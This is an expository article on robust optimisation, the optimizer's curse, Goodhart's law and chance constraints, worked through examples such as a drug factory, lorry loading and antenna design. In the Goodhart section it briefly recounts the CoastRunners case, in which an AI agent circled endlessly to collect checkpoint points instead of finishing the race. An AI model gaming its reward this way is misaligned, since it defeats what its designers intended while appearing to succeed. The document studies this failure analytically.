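# Robust optimisation, safety margins and mild optimisation: guarding against errors in the objective

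## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for choosing plans when the numbers behind the choice are uncertain. It favours a plan that still works when the estimates are somewhat wrong over the plan that scores best on those estimates. Engineers use safety margins for the same purpose, for example by designing a beam for more load than they expect it to carry. Mild optimisation is a more recent idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It aims to build agents that pursue a goal well enough without pursuing it as hard as possible. All three are hedges, meaning changes to an optimisation problem, or to the search for its solution, that protect against errors in its inputs. Hedging usually means choosing a plan with a lower estimated score. The first reason to do so is a statistical effect that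 appears even when every estimate is unbiased.

### A factory plan and its nominal problem

The textbook *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, begins with a company that makes two drugs from the same active agent, which it can extract from either of two raw materials. The company must choose how many kilograms of each material to buy and how many packs of each drug to make. These four numbers are its decision variables. Its objective, the quantity it wants to maximise, is profit. The constraints are the limits that any plan must respect: a budget of $100,000, 2,000 hours of labour, 800 hours of equipment time, storage for 1,000 kg of material, and enough agent in the material to fill the packs. Everything else is data. Some of the data are forecasts, such as future demand, and some are measurements of things that drift, such as the grams of agent in a kilogram of material.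 In both cases the company has only an estimate of the true value.

In the nominal problem, the company treats those estimates as exact. The solution is to buy 438.8 kg of the second material and none of the first, and to make 17,552 packs of the first drug, for a profit of $8,820. A gram of agent costs $10,000 from the first material and $9,995 from the second, so the second is 0.05% cheaper. But the second material's agent content can differ from the nominal figure by 2%, compared with 0.5% for the first. The company therefore relies entirely on the less dependable material for a price advantage one-fortieth the size of the possible error in its agent content.

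The nominal solution uses up both the budget and the agent. Suppose the agent content comes out 2% low half the time and 2% high the other half. With a low batch, the factory makes 2% fewer packs and profit drops by 21%, to $6,929. With a high batch, it gains nothing because it has no budget left to turn the extra agent into drugs. Average profit ends up about 11% below the calculated figure, even though the estimate of the content was right on average.

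### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest of several estimates is enough to cause disappointment, even without a tight constraint. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, but other fields had met it before. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list "error maximization", "optimization bias" and the machine-learning term "overfitting" as other names for it.

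In a simple case, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The recommended option is therefore worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

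The general result takes one line, and Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state it for losses, where lower is better. Write L(x) for the true expected loss of plan x, L̂(x) for its unbiased estimate, and x̂ for the plan with the lowest estimate. Then

E[ min L̂(x) ] ≤ min E[ L̂(x) ] = min L(x) ≤ E[ L(x̂) ].

In every possible sample of data, the lowest estimate is no higher than the estimate for any fixed plan, so the average of the lowest estimate is no higher than that plan's average estimate. This gives the inequality on the left. The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the inequality on the right holds because no plan can beat the truly best one. Together, these steps show that the loss the planner expects is on average too low. The argument does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

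As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse lies in an over-optimistic valuation and need not involve a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on experiments that compare several treatments, separates two quantities that add up to the disappointment. The first is how far the winner's estimate exceeds the true value of the best option. The second is regret, the gap between the true value of the best option and the true value of the one chosen. Regret depends only on which option the planner picks, whatever value the planner assigned to it. With three worthless options, regret is zero even though the forecast is wrong.

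A wrong forecast still does damage when someone uses it to decide whether to act at all. A firm that considers the same three worthless options and goes ahead whenever the best estimate exceeds 0.5 will approve one of them about two times in three.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The average disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value, in units of the standard deviation of the errors. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that draws on a standard AI textbook, gives a figure of about two for thirty options. An optimisation program may compare millions of plans, but if the errors are normally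 distributed, the average disappointment over n options never exceeds √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is about 5.3 for a million. It can exceed this limit if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme mistakes are more common.

Real differences between the options make it smaller. Smith and Winkler also ran the three-option case with true values evenly spaced apart, but a faulty simulation spoiled the disappointment figures. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give these instead:

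| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported 0.22 for a gap of one, less than half the correct value of 0.54. Part of that 0.54 is a real loss. The analyst picks a wrong option 27% of the time and gives up at least one unit each time, so regret accounts for at least 0.27 of the curse.

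Errors that the options share cause less disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the errors cancel out on average. An oil company comparing ways to develop one field is close to the second case, because a mistake about how much oil is in the ground raises or lowers every estimate together.

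Unequal errors are more dangerous because they distort the choice as well as the forecast. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal about ranking charities, describes how a more uncertain option can rank above a better one. Suppose one option has a true value of 1, which the analyst knows exactly, and a rival is worth 0 but is estimated with an error of standard deviation 3. The rival looks better 37% of the time. With ten such rivals and independent errors, at least one looks better than the good option 99% of the time.

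Small schools crowd the top of school rankings, as Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013) observes, but the worst schools also come from the smallest tenth, as the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in a message quoted by Gelman (2005). A small school's average swings more from year to year because fewer pupils go into it. The random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so an average over 25 pupils is four times as variable as one over 400. This rule goes back to Abraham de Moivre in 1730, and Wainer named *The Most Dangerous Equation* after it because of the harm that ignorance of it has caused. Someone who picks the top school is therefore selecting partly for smallness. Denrell and Liu (2012), cited in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, showed that choosing the top performer can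 be predictably wrong when reliability varies enough between options.

### Errors in the estimate and errors in the target

All the errors so far are estimation errors, meaning wrong values for quantities that the model contains, such as the agent content of a raw material or the average score of a school. Better measurement usually shrinks them, though not always. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied planners who fit a predictive model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a predictive model again to estimate how much better it is. Of 55 papers they found in *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies this way. To see how large the bias could get, they simulated placing refugees in cities under conditions where no placement policy could beat random assignment. The usual method still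 produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range in the published literature.

Checking the policy on a separate sample removes the curse when the errors are pure noise. Bastani and colleagues prove that this check can fail when the predictive model is too simple to match reality, because such a model stays biased even with infinite data. This is still an estimation error, because the planners in that example want employment and can measure a policy's effect on it from real outcomes under random assignment. After receiving the critique, the research group behind one of the refugee-matching algorithms produced estimates that avoid the predictive model and used them to establish that the gains were real.

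A specification error is a gap between the objective written down and what the people who wrote it want. The drug company maximises profit over one production run, but suppose its owners also care about never leaving a hospital short. Weighing the raw material, however carefully, will not reveal that concern, because the problem does not include hospital shortages. Profit here is a proxy, the measurable objective that someone optimises in place of the true one.

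If a proxy ranks all the options in the same order as the true objective, maximising it picks the same winner, even if the two give different values. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI training, accordingly defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the order of preference. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) recalls an AI agent that earned points for hitting checkpoints in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle forever collecting points without finishing the race. It received exactly the score the designers had specified, so counting the points more accurately would not have helped.

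The result is usually called Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, made in 1975 about monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the popular version covers. In the "regressional" form, which is the optimizer's curse again, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. In the "extremal" form, hard selection reaches unusual situations where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the "causal" form, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades. In the "adversarial" form, other people with their own aims exploit the measure once they know that it counts.

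A planner has more information for hedging against estimation errors than against specification errors. The planner can often judge how large an estimation error might be from the scatter of repeated measurements and the track record of past forecasts. Such data do not show a specification error, because any test that scores the proxy will pass. Maier and colleagues state formally that a bound on how far a trained model falls short of its written objective gives no bound on how far it falls short of the intended one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, has argued that a strong search will select for errors in the target just as it does for errors in the estimates. The distinction between the two kinds of error is not perfectly sharp. A reward model that an AI company learns from human ratings can be wrong both because there were too few ratings and because the raters rewarded something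 other than what the company wanted.

### Where a hedge can act

Suppose every plan's estimated value is within ε of its true value, and the search finds a plan within δ of the highest estimate. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) notes that the chosen plan falls short of the best one by at most 2ε + δ. This is because the best plan may look worse than it is by up to ε, the chosen plan may look better than it is by up to ε, and the search may miss the highest estimate by up to δ. A faster computer reduces δ but not ε. The assumption is also strong, because ε has to cover every plan the search could reach, including kinds that nobody has tried. A good average record on familiar plans does not establish that.

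Taken at face value, the inequality counts against mild optimisation: a deliberately weaker search raises δ and gains nothing. Restraint in the search can pay only if the errors are uneven, and larger among the plans that a stronger search would find. Whether they are is a question about the particular problem. A planner can hedge in four places:

- The estimate. The drug company can enter a lower figure for the agent content, or pull each plan's estimated value towards what it would have expected beforehand, which is the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend.
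- The constraints. It can insist that the agent suffice for every content within 2% of the nominal figure, or that it suffice with a probability of at least 95%.
- The objective. It can maximise the profit it would make in the worst case, or its average profit under the least favourable of several probability distributions.
- The search itself. It can leave the problem as written and stop looking early, as Maier and colleagues suggest for the training of AI systems, or choose at random among plans that score reasonably well.

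## Worst-case robust optimisation

The drug company can protect its plan by changing one constraint, so that the purchased material contains enough agent to fill the packs whenever the first material's agent content is within 0.5% of nominal and the second's is within 2%. At the bottom of those ranges, a gram of agent costs $10,050 from the first material and $10,199 from the second, so the company now buys only the first. It buys 877.7 kg, makes 17,467 packs and earns $8,295. This is 6% less than the $8,820 it calculated for the nominal plan, but the company earns it at any content in the range. The nominal plan averaged only about $7,900 when the content varied.

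The range of contents is an uncertainty set, the set of data values against which a solution must hold. Requiring every constraint to hold for all data in the set turns the nominal problem into its robust counterpart. For a linear program, where the objective and the constraints are sums of decision variables multiplied by coefficients, the robust counterpart is

minimise c·x subject to a·x ≤ b for every (a, b) in U,

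where x is the plan, c holds the costs, and U is the uncertainty set. If the costs are uncertain too, the planner minimises a new variable t and requires the total cost to stay below t for all data in the set. An uncertain objective then becomes one more uncertain constraint.

This is a version of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald put at the centre of decision theory. Under this rule, the best option is the one whose worst outcome is best. The rule needs no probabilities, but the choice depends entirely on which outcomes count as possible. The uncertainty set keeps the rule usable by excluding some possibilities. If the drug company allowed for raw material with no agent in it, the maximin choice would be to buy nothing.

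Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, defend the approach for "hard" constraints, which a plan must never break. For example, a small unplanned force can make a badly designed bridge unstable, and a chemical plant cannot use more of an ingredient than the previous stage produced. In the basic method, the planner fixes every decision before seeing the data. The plan must then meet every constraint, without even a small violation, for all data in the uncertainty set, but it has no guarantee if the data fall outside that set.

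### Intervals, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a lorry can carry 1,020 kg, and a planner wants to load ten crates of each of four goods. The listed weights per crate are 30, 25, 20 and 15 kg, so the nominal load is 900 kg. The true weights may differ from these by up to 6, 5, 3 and 2 kg per crate. All ten crates of a good share the same error, so the errors can raise the load by as much as 60, 50, 30 and 20 kg respectively.

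The oldest approach lets every coefficient take its worst value at once. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the usual inequalities with a requirement that whole sets of possible data fit within the limits. With an interval for each coefficient, a constraint with nominal coefficients aⱼ and largest deviations dⱼ becomes

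Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

For the lorry, this gives 900 + 160 = 1,060 kg, so the planner must leave something behind. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this approach extremely conservative, because the coefficients of a constraint do not usually all take their worst values at once.

They prefer ellipsoids, which are stretched spheres around the nominal data. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box that the intervals form, and those corners are where many coefficients are at their extremes together. The constraint becomes

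Σ aⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b,

where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root reflects the way independent errors partly cancel. With n equal deviations, the interval margin grows in proportion to n and the ellipsoidal margin in proportion to √n. For the lorry, the square root comes to 86 kg, so Ω = 1 gives a protected load of 986 kg. An ellipsoid with Ω = 3 gives 1,158 kg, which is more than the load when every error is at its worst. A large ellipsoid reaches beyond the intervals when there are few coefficients, so planners often use only the part where the two sets overlap.

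Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a third set, which Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) describe in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*. Each coefficient can vary within an interval, but at most Γ of them, a number called the budget of uncertainty, may differ from their nominal values. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting Γ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives full interval protection. If Γ = 2 for the lorry's four weights, the worst pair of errors adds 60 + 50 = 110 kg, and the resulting load of 1,010 kg still fits. With Γ = 3, the worst-case load rises to 1,040 kg, which is too heavy.

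### How duality removes the inner worst case

The worst pair is easy to find once the load is fixed. But the solver, the program that searches for the best plan, has to choose the load, and the worst pair depends on that choice. The planner can write one constraint for each possible combination when there are four goods, but 200 uncertain coefficients with Γ = 34 give more than 10³⁸ combinations, which is too many to write out.

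Linear-programming duality avoids the list. Write hⱼ = dⱼxⱼ for the most that good j can add to the load, and zⱼ for the fraction of that deviation that occurs. The worst case is then itself a small linear program:

maximise Σ hⱼzⱼ subject to Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ 1.

Allowing fractions makes no difference when Γ is a whole number, because the worst case still puts full deviations on the Γ largest terms.

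Now take any numbers λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0 such that λ + pⱼ ≥ hⱼ for every good. For every permitted choice of z,

Σ hⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ (λ + pⱼ)zⱼ ≤ Γλ + Σ pⱼ.

The first step holds because each λ + pⱼ is at least hⱼ. The second holds because the zⱼ add up to at most Γ and none exceeds one. The right-hand side is therefore a ceiling on the worst case, and the duality theorem guarantees that the lowest such ceiling equals the worst case exactly. The load is safe if and only if there are some λ and pⱼ that satisfy

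Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b, λ + pⱼ ≥ dⱼxⱼ, λ ≥ 0, pⱼ ≥ 0.

Showing that a maximum stays below a limit requires checking every case, but a single example is enough to show that a minimum does. The solver can search for that example and the plan at the same time. Every expression is linear, so the robust problem is still a linear program. Protecting a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients adds 201 variables and 200 inequalities, besides the sign conditions. If some xⱼ can be negative, an extra variable represents its absolute value.

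For the lorry with Γ = 2, the values λ = 30 and p = (30, 20, 0, 0) meet all four conditions. They give a ceiling of 2 × 30 + 50 = 110 kg, which matches the worst pair. Here λ is also how much the ceiling rises if the budget increases to Γ = 3, since a third wrong weight would add another 30 kg.

An ellipsoid leads to a conic quadratic program, which contains square roots of sums of squares but which solvers still handle efficiently. Other problems can become much harder. For example, no fast general method is known for finding the route with the shortest worst-case travel time, even with only two possible sets of travel times. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the budget set avoids this difficulty when only the costs are uncertain. For a problem with n yes-or-no choices, solving at most n + 1 ordinary versions of the problem gives the robust answer.

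### How often a protected constraint can fail

A smaller set leaves some bad cases uncovered, but two theorems bound the probability that the constraint is violated. If the errors are independent, average zero and stay within their intervals, a solution protected by an ellipsoid of size Ω violates the constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). An Ω of about 3.03 keeps this probability below 1%, and 5.26 keeps it below one in a million. For the budget set, the bound is exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients, provided the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically about their nominal values.

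With 200 uncertain coefficients, this budget bound requires Γ of about 43 to keep the chance of violation below 1%. A sharper bound from Bertsimas and Sim lowers Γ to about 34. At that value, the bound equals the chance that 200 fair coins give at least (200 + 34)/2 = 117 heads, which is just under 1%. The planner therefore protects against 17% of the coefficients taking their worst values. For 2,000 coefficients, Γ is about 105, or 5% of them, because the necessary budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of coefficients. With only four, as in the lorry example, a planner who wants a risk below 1% needs full protection, because if each weight is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its interval, all four are at the top one time in sixteen.

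The most important assumption here is that the errors are independent. If all 200 coefficients come from one faulty instrument, they can move together from one end of their intervals to the other. A plan with no slack beyond its protection at Γ = 34 would then fail half the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting an ellipsoid probabilistically only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and extreme ones are rare.

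The bounds also assume that the choice of plan is independent of the errors. This is reasonable for manufacturing errors, which arise after the design is complete, but less safe for errors in the estimates that the planner used to choose the plan. As the three worthless options showed, the true value of a chosen option is more likely to lie below its estimate than above it, which breaks the symmetry that the theorem requires. The theorems that limit the probability of violation therefore do not automatically correct for the optimizer's curse. The worst-case guarantee still holds however the planner made the choice. If the true data lie in the set, the result is never worse than the robust value.

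### Small errors in an antenna and in ninety linear programs

Ben-Tal and colleagues designed an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The decision variables are the weights that amplify each ring's signal. The constraints keep the antenna's response between 0.9 and 1 in the directions of interest, from 77° to 90° above the plane of the rings. The objective is to minimise the sidelobe level, which is the largest response between 0° and 70°. The nominal optimum has a sidelobe level of 0.018.

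Manufacturers cannot set the weights exactly. The study multiplied each weight by an independent random error, drew 100 samples at each error size, and compared the nominal design with two robust designs built to withstand errors of 0.1%. The ranges below run from the best sample to the worst.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | With 0.1% errors | With 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
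| Ellipsoidal robust | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 | 0.0657 to 0.0712 |
| Interval robust | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 | 0.1077 to 0.1151 |

Errors of one part in a thousand make the nominal design useless, producing responses in the hundreds. Such small errors can have this effect only if the design adds up enormous signals that almost cancel. The robust constraints include a margin that grows with the weights, so a design with enormous weights no longer looks good. This also helps explain why the robust designs hold up against errors twenty times larger than those they were built for. The ellipsoidal design has a sidelobe level about 40% lower than the interval design, with nearly the same resistance to random errors.

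The same near-cancellation occurs in ordinary planning problems. PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of mostly real-world problems for testing solvers. One of its constraints requires a sum to be at least 23.4. At the nominal optimum, one term of about +105,000 and several negative terms totalling about −105,000 add up to exactly 23.4. Coefficients such as 8.598819 are probably measurements accurate to three or four digits. If each is off by 0.1% in the worst direction, the sum falls short by 105, or 450% of the required amount. With random errors of the same size, the constraint fails half the time, and the shortfall exceeds 150% with probability 0.18. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the error size as 0.01%, but a 450% shortfall requires 0.1%.

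In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems. They treated a coefficient as uncertain if it appeared in an inequality and was not a simple fraction. Perturbing these coefficients by 0.01% made the nominal solutions of 13 problems violate at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side.

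In the PILOT4 constraint, a violation of 450% is only one part in a thousand of the quantities that flow through it. The plan fails if the constraint describes material that must physically exist, but the damage may be slight if a small stock or a late purchase could cover the gap. The researchers also inferred the uncertainty from how the numbers looked, without records of how accurate the measurements were. The study still shows that a solver can return a solution whose feasibility depends on digits that nobody has measured, and that this happened in about one in seven problems.

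### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the loss in nominal objective value that a planner accepts in return for protection. In the NETLIB problems, robust solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1% never lost more than 1% of the objective. Ben-Tal and colleagues found an even better trade-off in the design of a truss, a frame of thin bars that should bend as little as possible under a given load. A stray force only 1% as large as the main load could bend the nominal truss 17 times as much as the main load did. The robust truss bent 0.24% more than the nominal one under the main load, and hardly more than that in the worst case it was protected against.

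Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on the problem of filling a knapsack from 200 items whose weights could each be wrong by 10%. Limiting the chance of overfilling it to 0.57% reduced the value of its contents by 1.54%, and full interval protection reduced it by 5.5%. Protection worsened the antenna's performance far more, raising its sidelobe level to 3.6 times the nominal one. But the nominal level is a poor baseline, because no real antenna could achieve it.

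Bertsimas and colleagues also measured the trade-off for an investor choosing among ten market indices, using 300 months of past returns. They compared three kinds of uncertainty set with an exact method that minimised the probability of losing money for a given average return. When future returns followed the historical pattern perfectly, the exact method lowered the probability of loss by at most 2–3% compared with the better robust portfolios. The budget set did worse than the other two and looked conservative. When the researchers shifted each return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods beat the exact portfolio at every level of return they tried, and the budget set was the most dependable, with results that barely changed. This was a single random trial, although they call the result typical.

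Computing time also favoured the robust methods in that test. Eight exact problems took 5.2 hours, while 600 robust ones took under ten minutes.

Published prices of robustness are not always comparable. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines the price as the performance that a robust design gives up in the nominal scenario. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), on local public bodies that buy electricity for residents, uses

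PoR(Γ) = (Z(Γ) − Z(0)) / Z(0),

where Z(Γ) is the optimal cost at budget Γ. The two definitions agree when only the constraints are uncertain. In the electricity study the market prices in the objective are uncertain, so Z(Γ) includes an allowance for adverse prices that may never occur. That allowance first rises with Γ and then falls, because the protected plans trade less on the market. Much of the remaining cost is income that the buyers forgo by generating less surplus power to sell. A planner who reads the whole figure as money lost in a normal year would overstate the price.

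### The charge of over-conservatism

Robust optimisation has a reputation for excessive caution. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls conservatism a hurdle to practical adoption outside settings that warrant extreme care. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) says that researchers have focused on making uncertainty sets large enough to guarantee safety and have paid less attention to the danger of making them too large. A planner who enlarges every interval for safety and then assumes that all the worst values occur together can give up a great deal to avoid a case that will practically never happen.

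*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, responds that the performance lost to robustness depends on the problem and its data, and is not fixed by the method. In a road network with several routes of similar length, avoiding a vulnerable bottleneck adds little travel time, but it adds a lot if the only alternative is a long detour. The tutorial recommends that planners always calculate this loss. The loss is small when some sturdier plan is almost as good as the nominal optimum, which explains the range of results above better than a general verdict on the method does. But this answers only part of the charge, because a small loss in one network does not justify an unnecessarily large uncertainty set in another.

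Some of the caution comes from how the planner writes the problem. In a nominal problem, "spend at most the budget" and "spending plus money left over equals the budget" mean the same thing. In the robust counterpart of the second version, the planner must choose the amount left over before knowing the prices. No single amount can balance the equation for every price, so the problem may have no solution. Keeping the constraint as an inequality avoids this.

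#### Smaller sets

Ellipsoids and budgets were early responses to that criticism, and researchers are still working on how to fit them. Practitioners often have past observations but no obvious value for Γ. In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) build the budget set from the geometry of those observations. They bound how far the resulting plan can fall short of the best plan for the observed cases, and in their experiments the guarantees come close to the optimum. The guarantee covers only the observed data, so it does not extend to kinds of disruption missing from the record.

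#### Decisions that adjust later

The basic method can be too strict when planners are free to make some decisions after they have learned more. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example with two unknown coefficients, p and q, that each lie between ½ and 1½ and always add up to 2. The planner chooses non-negative amounts x and y with x + y = 1, such that

px + y ≥ 1 and x + qy ≥ 1.

A planner who sees the coefficients first can always find an answer by setting x = 1 if p is at least 1, and y = 1 otherwise. No answer exists if the planner must commit beforehand, because guarding against p = ½ forces x to be 0 and guarding against q = ½ forces y to be 0. The two coefficients can never both be ½, but in the robust counterpart each constraint must hold in its own worst case, regardless of the link between them.

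Adjustable robust optimisation lets later decisions depend on the data available by then. Searching over every possible decision rule is usually too hard, so planners often consider only simple rules, such as ordering a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of last week's demand. The chemical process designs priced in the 2025 study are adjustable because an operator can change some of a plant's settings after it is built.

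Waiting does not always improve the worst case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that if the data of each constraint vary separately and the possible plans are bounded, the robust optimum is no worse than the optimum for the single worst set of data, so even a planner who knew the data in advance could not guarantee a better result. Adjustment therefore improves the guarantee only where the same uncertainty affects several constraints, as in the example, though it may still improve the average result elsewhere.

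#### Sets learned from data

A fixed uncertainty set has to cover every situation that might arise, including those that current information rules out. An electricity company does not need to prepare for the full annual range of solar output on a day with a reliable forecast of clear skies. *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization* (2025) makes the uncertainty set depend on current information and observes that ignoring this information often leads to overly conservative solutions. But if the set is conditioned so narrowly that no data fit the current situation, it is empty, and the planner has no description of the uncertainty.

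*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) starts from conformal prediction, which uses past cases to size a set so that it contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any distribution, provided new cases resemble the old ones. Earlier conformal methods sized the set without regard to the decision it would inform. The 2026 method learns a set whose flat faces line up with the errors that matter most for the decision, so the set can be tight in those directions and the robust problem stays easy to solve. This can reduce needless caution, but it makes the protection depend more on the past data.

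### An exact optimum of a different function

A robust planner does not search less hard than a nominal one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) define the robust solution as an optimal solution of a problem with no uncertainty left in it. If f(x, ζ) is the cost of plan x under data ζ, the planner minimises

F(x) = the largest value of f(x, ζ) over all ζ in U,

among the plans that satisfy every constraint throughout U. The solver pursues the minimum of F as thoroughly as it would have pursued the minimum of the nominal cost. The hedge lies entirely in the change of function and constraints.

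Exact optimisation usually produces a plan with no margin beyond the uncertainty set. The drug company's robust plan has just enough agent at 0.5% below nominal and too little at 0.6%. The antenna coped with much larger errors than planned, but the robust counterpart did not guarantee that. Engineers who want more margin can enlarge the set and solve again, but the new plan will usually have no margin beyond the larger set.

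The uncertainty set is also built from estimates. The company switched to the first material because its content seemed to vary by only 0.5%. If the true variation were 3%, a gram of agent could cost $10,309, and the second material would have been the safer choice. A robust search favours options with small stated uncertainties, and among many options, some of those uncertainties will be small because someone has underestimated them. The optimizer's curse can then return through errors in the ranges instead of errors in the nominal values.

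An uncertainty set also covers only quantities in the model, so enlarging it cannot correct a specification error such as the missing concern for the hospital. Someone has to notice the omission and add that concern to the problem, perhaps as a minimum delivery or an uncertain penalty for shortages.

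## Chance constraints and limits on tail risk

Worst-case robust optimisation treats all data in the uncertainty set alike, however unlikely, but a planner who knows the probabilities can use them. In stochastic programming, the planner assumes a known probability distribution for the data and looks for the plan with the best average result. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* describes this as the first methodology for handling uncertain data in optimisation.

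Many stochastic programs have two stages. The planner makes "here and now" decisions before seeing the data and "wait and see" decisions afterwards. With a list of scenarios, in which scenario s has probability pₛ, the problem is

minimise c·x + Σ pₛ qₛ(x),

where c·x is the cost of the early decisions and qₛ(x) is the cost of the cheapest correction if scenario s occurs.

Suppose an electricity supplier can buy power a day ahead for $50 per megawatt-hour, or top up on the day for $200. Demand will be 80, 100 or 120 megawatt-hours with equal probability, and surplus power is worthless. A supplier who plans for the average demand buys 100 for $5,000 and then spends an average of $1,333 on top-ups, for an expected total of $6,333. Buying 120 costs $6,000 with no top-ups, so it is the solution to the stochastic program. In general, buying another unit in advance is worthwhile whenever the chance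 of needing it is above 50/200, or 25%.

The average includes disasters but gives rare ones little weight. Suppose one plan earns $10,000 for certain, while another earns $12,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $150,000 in the remaining case. The second plan has the higher average, at $10,380, but it could bankrupt a firm with only $100,000 in reserve. The planner could add the cost of bankruptcy to the objective, but someone would have to estimate it, and for a blackout or a collapsed bridge, such an estimate may be little more than a guess.

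### A cap on the probability of failure

A chance constraint sets a probability where a stochastic program would need a price. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the method for planning over time, after earlier work with Symonds on heating oil. The planner requires that

Prob{ g(x, ζ) ≤ 0 } ≥ 1 − α,

where g(x, ζ) is the amount by which plan x exceeds a limit under data ζ, and α is the risk that the planner accepts. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe this as a compromise with the demand that a constraint hold for all possible data, which can be too costly or even impossible.

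If the errors are normally distributed, the constraint has a simple form. Take the limit a·x ≤ b, and suppose the coefficients have independent normal errors, with means āⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the load a·x has mean Σ āⱼxⱼ and standard deviation √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²). Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The load then exceeds b with probability at most α exactly when b is at least z standard deviations above the mean:

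Σ āⱼxⱼ + z √(Σ σⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b.

This has the same form as the ellipsoidal robust constraint, with z in place of Ω and standard deviations in place of largest deviations. For a 1% risk, z is about 2.33.

Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts, and the actual flow differs from the scheduled flow by a normal error with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. To keep the risk of overload to 1%, the operator can schedule at most 100 − 2.326 × 5 = 88.4 megawatts. If the true standard deviation is 8 megawatts, the 11.6-megawatt margin is only 1.45 standard deviations, and the risk of overload is about 7%.

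Meeting a stricter target depends even more on the assumed distribution. An operator who wants to limit the risk to one in a million schedules 76.2 megawatts. If the true standard deviation is 8, the risk is about 0.15%, some 1,500 times the target.

Even if the risk of violating each constraint is capped, the chance that at least one is violated can be much higher than any individual cap. If 20 power lines each have an independent 2% risk of overload, the chance that at least one is overloaded is about 33%. To limit the risk across the whole network, a planner needs either a joint constraint, which is usually harder to handle, or much lower caps for the individual lines.

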